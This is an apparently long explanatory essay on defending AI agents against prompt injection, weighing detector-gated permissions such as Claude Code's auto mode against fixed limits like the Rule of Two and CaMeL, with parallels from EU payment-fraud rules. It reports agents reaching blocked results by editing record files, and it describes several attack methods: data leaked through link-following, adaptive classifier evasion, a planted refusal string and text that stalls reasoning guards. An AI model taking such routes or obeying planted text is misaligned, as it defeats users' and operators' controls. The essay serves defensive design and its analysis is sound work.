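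### Ambiguous tasks and deliberate attacks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on harder cases. They wrote 128 prompts for tasks that involved operating software and servers. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open which items to act on, how far the effects might spread or how risky the work was. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each one with a predetermined correct answer.

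Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 87%. Anthropic's figure was lower, at 17%, partly because the tasks differed. Anthropic's figure covered dangerous actions from employees' real sessions, while Ji and colleagues deliberately chose requests in which the limits of the user's permission were unclear. They attribute the difference to the workload and do not consider the two results contradictory.

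The classifier also didn't check about 37% of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When a task called for a command-line tool that wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the files where the system kept its records. The miss rate reached 92.9% in tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files and resources.

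The unchecked edits would have required approval in manual mode. Auto mode removes that approval because of the type of action, so even a perfect classifier would not have stopped them. Version control offers some protection if the damage stays inside the project, but restoring a file doesn't necessarily undo what another program did after reading it.

The classifier also did poorly on the 160 actions that reached it. It missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. An operator who relaxed controls because of the 0.4% and 17% figures would badly misjudge its accuracy on tasks like these. The results don't show that manual approval would have been better, though, since people may also struggle with vague authorisation. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the test in April 2026.

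Some of those changes followed a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

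Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, against three recent Claude models in auto mode. None succeeded, but the models also resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier, so it and the probe had almost nothing left to stop. With permission checks off and no additional safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two attacks in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test does not show how well auto mode withstands attackers who adapt to it. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic's reply, as paraphrased in the article, was that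 auto mode is a convenience feature and not a security guarantee.

### Controls that the classifier cannot remove

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves, rather than leave the decision to the classifier, when a high-stakes change affects live infrastructure. Its documentation also warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

Several restrictions also apply regardless of the classifier. As Anthropic's *Auto mode config* explains, rules that deny an action or require a prompt run before the classifier. A team can therefore keep human approval for publishing code and let the classifier handle the rest. By default, commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical location, such as the user's entire home folder, don't go to the classifier either. In a terminal, Claude Code prompts the user and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

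Auto mode even removes some permissions that users have granted. Many users write rules that let Claude Code run any program in a given language without asking. Such a program could do almost anything, so auto mode ignores these broad rules and sends the commands to the classifier. Narrower rules still apply, so a command that matches one can run without a check, even if it includes a destructive option the user didn't think of. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier instead.

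The classifier's instructions contain two levels of prohibition. Soft denials cover actions such as overwriting shared code history, and the user can lift them by asking for that exact action. A vague request to tidy up the project isn't enough. Hard denials cover actions such as sending secrets to outsiders, and the classifier must refuse these even if the user asks. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

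A hard denial still depends on a detector, because the classifier has to identify an action as a data leak before it can block it. Anthropic therefore recommends ordinary deny rules for anything that must never happen. These rules match the form of a command and don't depend on the classifier, though a rule written for one form may miss another.

### A legal precedent in card payments

European payment law has for years let detectors relax a control, under much more exact conditions than those for AI agents. When people pay online in the EU, the payment firm must normally apply strong customer authentication, which means the payer proves their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. The firm may skip this baseline control if a detector, called a transaction risk analysis, finds that the payment looks safe.

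Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical rules, a payment qualifies only if three conditions hold. The analysis must find no warning signs, such as unusual spending. The amount must be below a cap. The firm's fraud rate must also be at or below a limit, which gets stricter as the amount rises. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets these limits:

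| Amount of payment | Fraud limit for cards | Fraud limit for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| Up to €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

This exemption isn't available for payments above €500. To calculate its fraud rate, a firm divides the value of fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type over the past 90 days. It must count fraud even if it recovers the money, and an audit must confirm that the figures are complete and accurate. Consult Hyperion's *PSD2 risk and reward* (2017), a commentary on the draft rules, noted that a firm would lose the exemption after exceeding its limit for two consecutive quarters.

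The limits apply to exempted and authenticated payments combined. Suppose a firm processes €1 million in online card payments, exempting €300,000 with a fraud rate of 0.09% and authenticating €700,000 with a rate of 0.03%. Fraud comes to €270 plus €210, or 0.048% of the total. The firm can therefore exempt payments of up to €250, even though the fraud rate on its exempted payments is above the 0.06% limit. Consult Hyperion pointed out another gap, which is that a firm can have many small frauds and still qualify because the rate is based on value.

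According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, firms used the risk-analysis exemption for about 29% of the remote card payments that they processed without strong authentication in 2024. Fraud accounted for 0.09% of the value of these payments in the first half of the year and 0.08% in the second. The rate for all card payments was 0.033%.

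Part of that gap exists because the overall rate includes payments in shops, where fraud is less common. Even so, firms had chosen the exempted payments because they looked safe. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments likely to qualify for common exemptions. An attacker would do the same against any detector that relaxes controls.

Such comparisons can mislead. For credit transfers, fraud rates were higher for authenticated payments than for exempted ones. The EBA and ECB explain that firms mostly authenticate larger or riskier transfers, which attract more fraud, while exempted transfers include those between a person's own accounts. Neither comparison measures how much fraud there would have been among the exempted payments if they had been authenticated. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions has the same problem, because auto mode and manual sessions may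 involve different kinds of work.

Reported payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose by 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion, including €1.3 billion of card fraud. More recent figures cover only the euro area. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) put fraud there at €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, up 8% on a year earlier, while the value of card fraud fell slightly. These totals don't separate the exempted payments from the rest.

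The EU is now replacing the law behind these rules. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected the new regulation to be published in the second half of 2026, with compliance required by the first half of 2028. They expected new technical standards on authentication and its exemptions between those dates. Zammit and Savona, two lawyers who reviewed the agreed text, say it keeps the exemption for risk analysis. The current limits still apply in the meantime.

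### What makes relaxation defensible

The payment exemption is defensible partly because firms can measure their detectors' mistakes. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar charge will usually complain, so firms tend to learn of a missed fraud within weeks. An AI agent that copies a confidential file to an attacker may leave no sign that the user would notice. Its operator has test results but knows much less about how often real attacks get through. The 17% and 81% miss rates for auto mode show how much test results can depend on the choice of tasks.

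The law also caps the loss from each mistaken exemption at €500. Agents' actions have no built-in cap, and one command can delete a company's database. An operator can set a rough cap by relaxing approval only for actions with small or reversible effects. In the email example, the agent might save a draft without approval but still need approval to send it. Anthropic's advice to review changes to live infrastructure by hand follows the same reasoning.

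A payment firm that skips strong authentication is liable for any unauthorised payment that results, so it has a financial reason to keep its detector accurate. Customers still bore about 38% of all card fraud losses in 2024 and 85% of all losses from credit transfer fraud, much of which involved tricking people into making the payment themselves. The EBA and ECB suggest that some firms may treat every authenticated transfer as authorised, which leaves the customer with the loss. A firm can't do this with an exempted payment, because the customer never completed authentication. When a coding agent destroys a user's work, by contrast, the user bears the loss first, while the company that built the classifier sets its error rates.

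Finally, the payment rules require a firm to go back to authenticating its customers if its detector lets too much fraud through. Auto mode also returns to manual approval, but only after the classifier has blocked several actions, so missed attacks don't trigger the return.

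## The case for fixed limits that do not consult a detector

Payment firms can tolerate a detector that misses some fraud, but Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that operators of AI agents can't tolerate missed injections. A detector may catch 99% of the injections in a test set, but in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls 99% a failing grade in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that get through.

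Willison compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison argues that if websites had relied on defences that failed 1% of the time, attackers would have broken into them almost at once.

Supporters of fixed limits assume that an injection will eventually take control of the agent. They want to limit what the system can do, so that a hijacked agent can't cause serious harm. OpenAI likewise holds that filtering inputs isn't enough and that designers should limit the damage from successful attacks.

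### Removing one of three abilities

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) warns against combining three abilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, follow it to look up private data, and send that data to the attacker. The agent in the email example has all three, since it can open the user's mailbox, reads a stranger's web page, and can send messages. If the designer removes any one of them, the attacker can no longer steal data this way.

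Outside communication covers more than email. An image that a tool loads from the web, or a link that the user clicks, can leak data through the address requested. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, and notes that the vendors usually fixed them by closing the route the data left by.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from data theft to other kinds of harm. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

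- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

In Meta's example, a spam message instructs an assistant called Email-Bot to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. The designer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties. Without A, Email-Bot reads mail only from trusted senders, so the spam never reaches it. Without B, it runs in a test environment that contains nothing worth stealing. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or must wait for a person to check each draft.

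An agent may also switch from one pair to another partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens those systems. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. None of these decisions depends on whether a detector has flagged the spam.

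Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without private data. As Willison (2025) reports in *Prompt injection*, the Meta security researcher Mick Ayzenberg replied that property B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B could change things only in a sandbox or a similarly isolated setting. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on the designer correctly identifying every system that matters.

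Some products offer such limits as an option. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts the outbound network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Injections can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, approves of the design because the restrictions are fixed and do not depend on an AI system that an attacker could fool.

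### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

The fence described earlier removes C as soon as the agent reads a stranger's page, so the agent can't email the summary. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the email tool and restricts what untrusted text can influence. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its two language models and the interpreter that connects them. In the email example they would work like this:

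1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: fetch the supplier's page, summarise it, send the summary to the colleague.
2. The interpreter runs the plan. It fetches the page and tags the text with its source and with who may read it.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The interpreter stores it as a tagged value, and the privileged model never sees it.
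4. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy that examines the call and its tags and returns "allow" or "deny". If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the email goes out, because the address came from the user.

The steps in the plan are the control flow, and the values that pass between them are the data flow. An injection on the supplier's page can distort the summary, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

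The tags matter more if the user asks the agent to email the contact address on the page. An injection could then cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. Willison's earlier design had the two models but no tags, so it was vulnerable to this attack. In CaMeL, the address carries the tag of the page it came from, so a policy can block the email or require the user's approval.

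According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, while performing comparably on the tasks. But somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and too many approval requests would again tire the user.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out another weakness of CaMeL: it checks each tool call only just before the call runs. Suppose an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after a security team approves. If the plan leaves out that approval, CaMeL detects the problem only at the last step, after a possibly long and costly investigation. CaMeL also has no natural way to express a requirement about the whole run, such as closing every incident ticket before finishing. CaMeLoT, their extension, translates the plan into a model of its possible paths and checks them all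 before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

### How much an unflagged input proves

All these designs can work without a detector. Ignoring a detector's output is reasonable if the absence of a flag reveals little about an input. A team at eBay measured how much it reveals in *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), running four detectors on 47,611 examples kept out of all tuning. The examples came from four collections and included attacks people wrote for an online game, injections hidden in documents, disguised attacks, and harmless prompts with suspicious words.

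Two of the detectors were versions of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small classifier, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The third, Jev, is a commercial model whose developer trained it to return reliable probabilities. The fourth was an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 prompted to estimate the probability of an attack. The table gives their error rates at the default threshold of 0.5. The last column applies those rates to the earlier example, in which 1 input in 10,000 is an attack.

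| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged | Unflagged inputs that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 64.9% | 4.8% | 1 in 14,700 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 93.2% | 10.0% | 1 in 9,700 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 90.8% | 14.3% | 1 in 9,400 |
| LLM judge | 17.1% | 13.0% | 1 in 50,900 |

Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged a larger share of the harmless inputs than of the attacks. With those error rates, an unflagged input is slightly more likely to be an attack than an unchecked one. The absence of a flag from Jev is weak evidence that an input is safe, while the absence of one from the judge is stronger evidence and makes an attack about five times less likely. In the earlier illustration, using a detector to relax controls was worse than having no detector if it missed more than a third of attacks. Of these four detectors, only the judge missed few enough attacks to avoid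 that outcome.

The detectors still missed most attacks at stricter thresholds. When Lan and colleagues allowed each one to flag only 1% of harmless inputs, Jev caught 12.5% of attacks, the judge 8.4%, and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 about 1% each.

Having a reviewer examine borderline cases would not catch most of the attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed, because the model gave them an average attack probability of about 1%. Jev gave its misses an average of 16%.

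### Why calibration did not help

A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often inputs are attacks, so that about 90% of the inputs it scores at 0.9 are attacks. Engineers often correct an overconfident detector with temperature scaling. They convert each probability *p* to its log-odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divide *z* by a constant *T*, and convert the result back to a probability. They choose *T* to fit a separate set of labelled examples.

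With *T* = 5, for example, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.29 and a score of 0.001 becomes 0.20. Both look less certain, but their order doesn't change. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 because its log-odds are zero, so no score crosses the threshold. Rescaling can't add information that the classifier didn't pick up from the text. When Lan and colleagues rescaled the larger Prompt Guard 2, the average score of its missed attacks rose from 0.01 to 0.29, but it still missed the same 39,119 attacks.

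Training a model for calibration from the start, as was done with Jev, did not solve the problem either. Jev's probabilities were about as accurate as the rescaled Prompt Guard 2's on two standard measures and less accurate on a third.

Lan and colleagues then let the detectors pass their least certain cases to the LLM judge, which served as the reviewer. They increased the share of inputs reviewed until the whole system missed no more than 1% of attacks. This required reviewing 91.9% of all inputs with the larger Prompt Guard 2, and about 92.5% with the smaller version and with Jev. The systems still blocked between 41% and 46% of harmless inputs. So much review was necessary partly because the detectors were confident when they missed attacks, and an attack that scores close to zero is among the last to reach the reviewer.

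A real system that sees few attacks would send a different share of inputs to review than this test did, because 88% of the test inputs were attacks, most of them from a single collection. But some of the effect would remain. With the larger Prompt Guard 2, the system handled only about 3,860 inputs without review, and the test included 5,630 harmless ones. Even if all of those 3,860 were harmless, at least 31% of the harmless inputs went to the reviewer.

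Lan and colleagues also set the reviewer to an extreme threshold, one that missed no attacks in a separate set of examples but flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs in that set. A more balanced threshold would block fewer harmless inputs but let more attacks through. The miss rates in the table don't depend on the share of attacks in the test, but they do depend on the kinds of attack. An operator who faces simpler attacks may see much lower rates.

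### Different blind spots and adaptive attackers

Combining detectors helps when they miss different attacks. In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a pool of detectors on 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs. A small classifier called DeBERTa caught every tool attack but missed 36% of the hidden attacks. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model used as the judge, missed 21% of the tool attacks and 14% of the hidden ones.

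SCOUT looks up similar past inputs to predict which of the cheaper detectors will classify the new one correctly. It takes a weighted vote among those detectors and usually consults the judge if they disagree too much. SCOUT missed 6.3% of attacks, compared with 11.8% for the judge alone, but it flagged 7.2% of harmless inputs, compared with 2.1% for the judge.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the missed attacks to an agent with simulated tools, and all 16 that got past SCOUT led to the harmful action. With no detector, 252 of the 255 attacks did. The agent ran on a small open model, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones, such as the Claude models that resisted nearly all of Trajectory Labs' attacks without a classifier. But for an agent that is easy to fool, almost every miss becomes a successful attack unless some other control stops it.

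A detector that does well on one set of attacks may do poorly on another. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate classifier that reached 97.3% accuracy on their own benchmark but caught only 25% to 47% of the attacks on three others. They did not test SCOUT against attackers who adapt to it.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested adaptive attacks, though on classifiers that look for harmful requests rather than prompt injections. An automated search added text to harmful prompts until a DeBERTa classifier scored them as safe. A second classifier, which the search had not targeted, flagged 37 of 49 such prompts. When the attack took a second classifier into account, 11 of 20 prompts got past both. That attacker had full access to the two classifiers, which were closely related, so an outsider would probably find the task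 harder.

Leong also built a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with its normal ones and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. When the mix of prompts changed abruptly, the monitor raised a correctly timed alarm, with no false alarm on ordinary traffic, in 87% of 800 runs. When prompts were optimised to fool DeBERTa, the monitor using DeBERTa's own scores failed in 38 of 40 runs because the attack had made those scores look normal. The 40 runs reused only 22 prompts, so they show that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

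In a 2025 study that Willison describes, adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

Repeated attempts don't always succeed, however. In 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and was instructed never to reveal secrets in response to anything in an email. If the attempts were independent and equally skilled, the true success rate was probably below 0.05%. Willison agrees that newer models are much harder to fool, but advises against relying on them where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

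### What fixed limits cost and what they leave open

The main objection to fixed limits is that they make agents less useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper that proposes patterns that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said Lockdown Mode isn't suitable for everyone because it removes some functions, and recommended it for people at elevated risk. Meta concedes that some popular uses don't fit the Rule of Two, such as an agent that works in the background, where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

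Designers who want all three properties must then rely on approval requests, but testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Meta also acknowledges this weakness, giving the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

Actions that the limits allow can also cause harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injection can send out sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message if its policy checks where the data came from and who may read it. But if the policy checks only the recipient, a supplier's page can still plant a false price in the summary, and the colleague may act on it. Meta also warns that the Rule of Two doesn't protect against misinformation in an agent's answers or against the agent's own mistakes.

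Designers can also get the limits wrong. Anthropic allowed Claude's chat assistant to open only web addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, which should have prevented an injection from hiding private data in an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Researcher Ayush Paul built a site on which the assistant's choice of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by removing the tool's ability to follow such links.

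The fix closed that route for every attacker, however they worded their instructions. A developer who retrains a detector on a newly discovered attack can't be sure it will catch the next variation. Fixed limits are therefore easier to repair than detectors, but they may still have gaps.

### Whether a flag should interrupt anyone

A tighten-only detector can be added to any of these limits, as it is in Harn's approval gate. Meta recommends using Prompt Guard alongside the Rule of Two, even though the rule is designed to work without reliable injection detection. Supporters of fixed limits and supporters of the tighten-only rule both keep the baseline controls in place for unflagged inputs, however low their scores.

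The tighten-only rule allows a flag to stop work until somebody responds. But a strict supporter of fixed limits would only log the flag, because the limits should already have made the attack harmless and most flags are false.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million inputs and 100 attacks, a flag cuts an attack's chance of success from 30% to 5%. With the error rates that Lan and colleagues measured, the LLM judge would prevent about 21 successful attacks and interrupt about 130,000 harmless tasks, or roughly 6,300 for each attack prevented. The larger Prompt Guard 2 would prevent fewer than two successful attacks and interrupt about 100,000 harmless tasks.

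If fixed limits have already reduced the chance of success to 2%, and a flag lowers it to 1%, the judge prevents less than one attack for the same 130,000 interruptions. Logging looks sensible in that case, unless the remaining attack could be catastrophic. A more precise detector would also change the balance, because at auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4%, interruptions would fall to about 4,000.

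Some ways of tightening controls don't interrupt anyone. When the detector flags an input, the system could limit the agent to saving an email as a draft, which the user can send later. This prevents the same theft as an approval request and takes less of the user's attention, though it still delays a harmless email.

Logged flags can also be useful. OpenAI's security team looks for attack campaigns so that it can block them quickly. Willison distrusts detectors as a barrier but welcomes this use of monitoring, because a central provider can spot a new pattern across all its users. This mainly protects people the attacker hasn't reached yet. Unless a fixed limit stopped it, the first victim's email has already gone out by the time anyone reads the log.

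## How attackers use false alarms to deny service

If a system blocks outgoing email whenever its detector flags a page, an attacker can stop the email by triggering a false alarm. Suppose a company's agent reads a supplier's site and emails a summary to an employee. If the site allows comments, a visitor who wants to disrupt the company's work can post one that looks like an attack. The detector flags the page and the system blocks the harmless summary, even if the agent never reads the comment.

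Denying service this way is easier than stealing data, which requires an attacker to get past the detector and then fool the agent. To stop work, an attacker can plant a crude, well-known injection that any good detector should flag. A more accurate detector offers little protection, because the harm comes from how the system responds to the alarm. Greater accuracy reduces mistakes on harmless pages, but a page with a planted injection really does contain something that looks like an attack.

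The tighten-only rule doesn't limit how much service an attacker can deny with false alarms. If an attacker can trigger a flag on every input, users can complete only the legitimate tasks that the tightened controls allow, which may be close to none if the system blocks flagged inputs. If a detector can only relax controls, flagged inputs face the baseline controls. False alarms can then remove the convenience of relaxed controls, but users can still complete as many legitimate tasks as they could under the baseline. Fixed limits don't depend on flags, so attackers can't use false alarms to tighten them.

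Availability is therefore better under both rival views than under the tighten-only rule, unless *u₁* is close to *u₀*. A designer who wants to keep the rule needs responses that stop as little legitimate work as possible.

### Older versions of the problem

Ptacek and Newsham's *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998) describes the same weakness in intrusion detection systems that respond automatically. Data sent over the internet carries its sender's address, but the sender can forge it. An attacker can fake an attack from an address the victim depends on, and the detection system then blocks that address. Their example is a network's DNS servers, which look up the numeric addresses of websites and other computers.

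The damage a forger could do depended on how the system responded to an alarm. Some systems only closed the connection that seemed to carry the attack, so a forger could break individual connections but rarely disrupt the whole network. Others reprogrammed the network's routers to refuse all traffic from the apparent source. This worked better against real attackers, but it also gave forgers much more power. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that some kinds of attack may never justify an automatic response, because anyone can forge them.

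They also tested four commercial products. In one test, they sent an attack over a connection that nobody had opened, so the target computer would have ignored it. Two products reported an attack anyway. An attacker could easily have made those two blame an attack on another address.

Attackers can also exploit systems that write their own rules. In the early 2000s, researchers built defences that watched for new computer worms and automatically generated rules to filter them out. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker could lead such a system to generate rules that block normal traffic on the network it protects. Checking each new rule against a collection of normal traffic doesn't always prevent this. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok presented two versions of the attack that the check can't stop if the normal traffic has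 certain common characteristics.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls these availability attacks, which cause so many false positives and false negatives that a learning system becomes unusable. It distinguishes them from integrity attacks, which make the system classify something harmful as harmless. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno and colleagues, 2010) links availability attacks more closely to false positives. In one of its examples, a merchant wants a detector to block a competitor's sales traffic. In another, an attacker sends spam full of ordinary words to a filter that learns from incoming mail, until the filter starts to block normal messages.

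The 2006 paper adds that an availability attack may drive administrators to switch the detector off. The attacker could then follow the false alarms with a real attack. Under the tighten-only rule, that attack would still face the baseline controls. If the operator had relaxed the controls because of the detector and forgot to restore them, the attack would face much weaker ones.

### Short texts that get harmless requests blocked

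In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) measured how easily an attacker can provoke false flags in safeguards for language models. They tested separate detectors, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and chat models that refuse harmful requests themselves. In their main scenario, the user's software combines each request with stored text called a prompt template. The attacker adds a short text to the template, so it reaches the safeguard with every request. A search program finds this text by altering a plainly harmful one until it is short and no longer obviously harmful but still triggers the safeguard.

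The researchers then sent harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and maths problems. In the table, "full" access means the attacker could inspect the safeguard's internal parameters, while "queries" means the attacker could only send it text and see the answers. The lengths are averages for text placed at the end of the request.

| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Length in characters | Blocked, text at end | Blocked, text at random position |
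|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Full | 42 | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Full | 35 | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | 40 | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna | Full | 28 | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries | 12 | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries | 14 | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Queries | 16 | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable than older ones. GPT-4o was much less vulnerable, blocking only 0.7% of requests when attacked with texts the researchers had developed against Llama Guard 3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models that reason step by step are harder to confuse, but GPT-4o isn't usually classed as a reasoning model, so the cause is unclear. Losing even 12% of requests would seriously disrupt most businesses.

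When attackers had full access, two existing jailbreak defences reduced the share of blocked requests to about 40% at best. One defence randomly alters the text before the safeguard reads it, and the other adds wording that a program has optimised to counteract attacks. Both also made the safeguards nearly useless, because the safeguards then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

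An attacker who can influence a model's training doesn't need to keep adding text. Zhang and colleagues made GPT-3.5 refuse 57% of harmless requests with 10 altered training examples. With 20 examples and an innocent-looking trigger sentence in the template, it refused 78%. The figures for GPT-4o were 2% and 12.5%. Such an attack can also target particular topics. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes one that altered 2% of the safety training data and made Llama 3.1-8B, an open model, refuse about 72% of harmless requests on the targeted topics.

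These attacks require a lot of access. The attacker has to either get access to the model's training data or change a template on the user's computer, perhaps through a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a bad one. An attacker with that much access could often cause more direct damage, though that damage might be easier to notice.

Attackers don't need to break in to reach the detector of an agent that reads outside content. The agent fetches text from strangers as part of its work, so they can use a comment, a shared document or an email. The percentages in the table may not apply to these agents, since a commenter can't choose where the text ends up in the agent's input, and the attack worked best on short requests. But a commenter doesn't need to keep the text short or innocent-looking, and can paste in an entire injection.

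### A test string that stopped Claude

Starting with the Claude 4 models, a classifier could cut off a response partway through, leaving the developer's software with an unfinished answer and no refusal message. For a time, Anthropic published a test string that always triggered such a refusal, so that developers could check how their software handled it. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains how an attacker could stop Claude by placing the string in a web form, a company wiki, a log file or any other text that an application passes to Claude. Malware authors have also used the technique.

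The refusals could continue because a chat application typically sends the model the whole conversation with each new message. Once the string was in the conversation, Claude refused every later request until the application removed the string or started a new conversation. In a group chat, one participant could block the model for everyone by posting the string.

*The Refusal String Attack* describes one such case. It was written by the affected AI agent, which is built on Claude. A scheduled task regularly fetched the agent's Wikipedia talk page, which is a public discussion page. Someone posted the string there, with a comment about testing Claude's "killswitch". From then on, each session that fetched the page ended without an error message. The logs showed violations of the usage policy, which made it look as if the agent was misbehaving. Removing the Wikipedia task didn't help, apparently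 because the string was still in the history saved from earlier runs. It took twelve hours to find the cause. The agent's operator then cleared the history and added a filter that replaces the string before it reaches the model.

By May 2026 Anthropic had changed this behaviour so that the string no longer triggers a refusal. A filter worked because the string never varied, but no filter can list every text a detector might flag. Some of Frichette's other recommendations work whatever the flagged text says. An application can remove that text from the history before retrying, switch to a simpler fallback, and alert someone when refusals suddenly increase. Such an alert would probably have shortened the twelve hours.

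### Guards that reason at length

Attackers can also stop an agent's work by planting text that keeps its detector busy. Some agents rely on a guard, a language model that reasons about each proposed action before the agent may carry it out. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that imitates the guard's safety checklist, which led the guard to do far more analysis than necessary.

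In tests on eight models, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the attack made the guards produce 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as they did on harmless text of the same length. Six earlier methods for slowing down language models increased the reasoning of one of these guards by at most 20%.

The worst delay occurred in a system of cooperating agents, where a single check took 12 minutes, or 148 times as long as normal. On average, checks in that system took about 10 times as long as normal when the planted text was in a tool's output, and only 1.6 times as long when it was in the user's own instructions. In an online shop built for another test, hidden text on the pages raised the average check time from 1.3 seconds to 35 seconds.

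The delays spread to agents that had not read the planted text. In one test, four worker agents shared a guard. While the guard processed one poisoned document, the other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system's throughput fell by 23%. In a test with coding agents, the researchers planted the text in a software project's README file, where it can slow down every later session that reads the file, including other developers' sessions. The planted text also caused the guard to rate harmless actions as medium or high risk.

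A natural remedy is to limit how long the guard may reason. Zhou and colleagues tried a 30-second limit on ten shopping tasks. The agent completed five of them when there was no attack. Under attack, when a timeout blocked the action, the agent completed three tasks and had 34 of its 55 actions blocked. When a timeout allowed the action, the agent completed six tasks, but in one of them it entered payment details and placed an order although ten of the guard's checks had timed out. Ten tasks are too few to make much of the difference between three, five and six, but the blocked and unchecked actions show that the limit only replaced one kind of failure with another.

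Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whichever policy the defender chooses, which is true if the guard is the only control. Under the tighten-only rule, the baseline controls still apply after a timeout, so an order that needs the user's approval waits for it while the agent keeps searching the shop.

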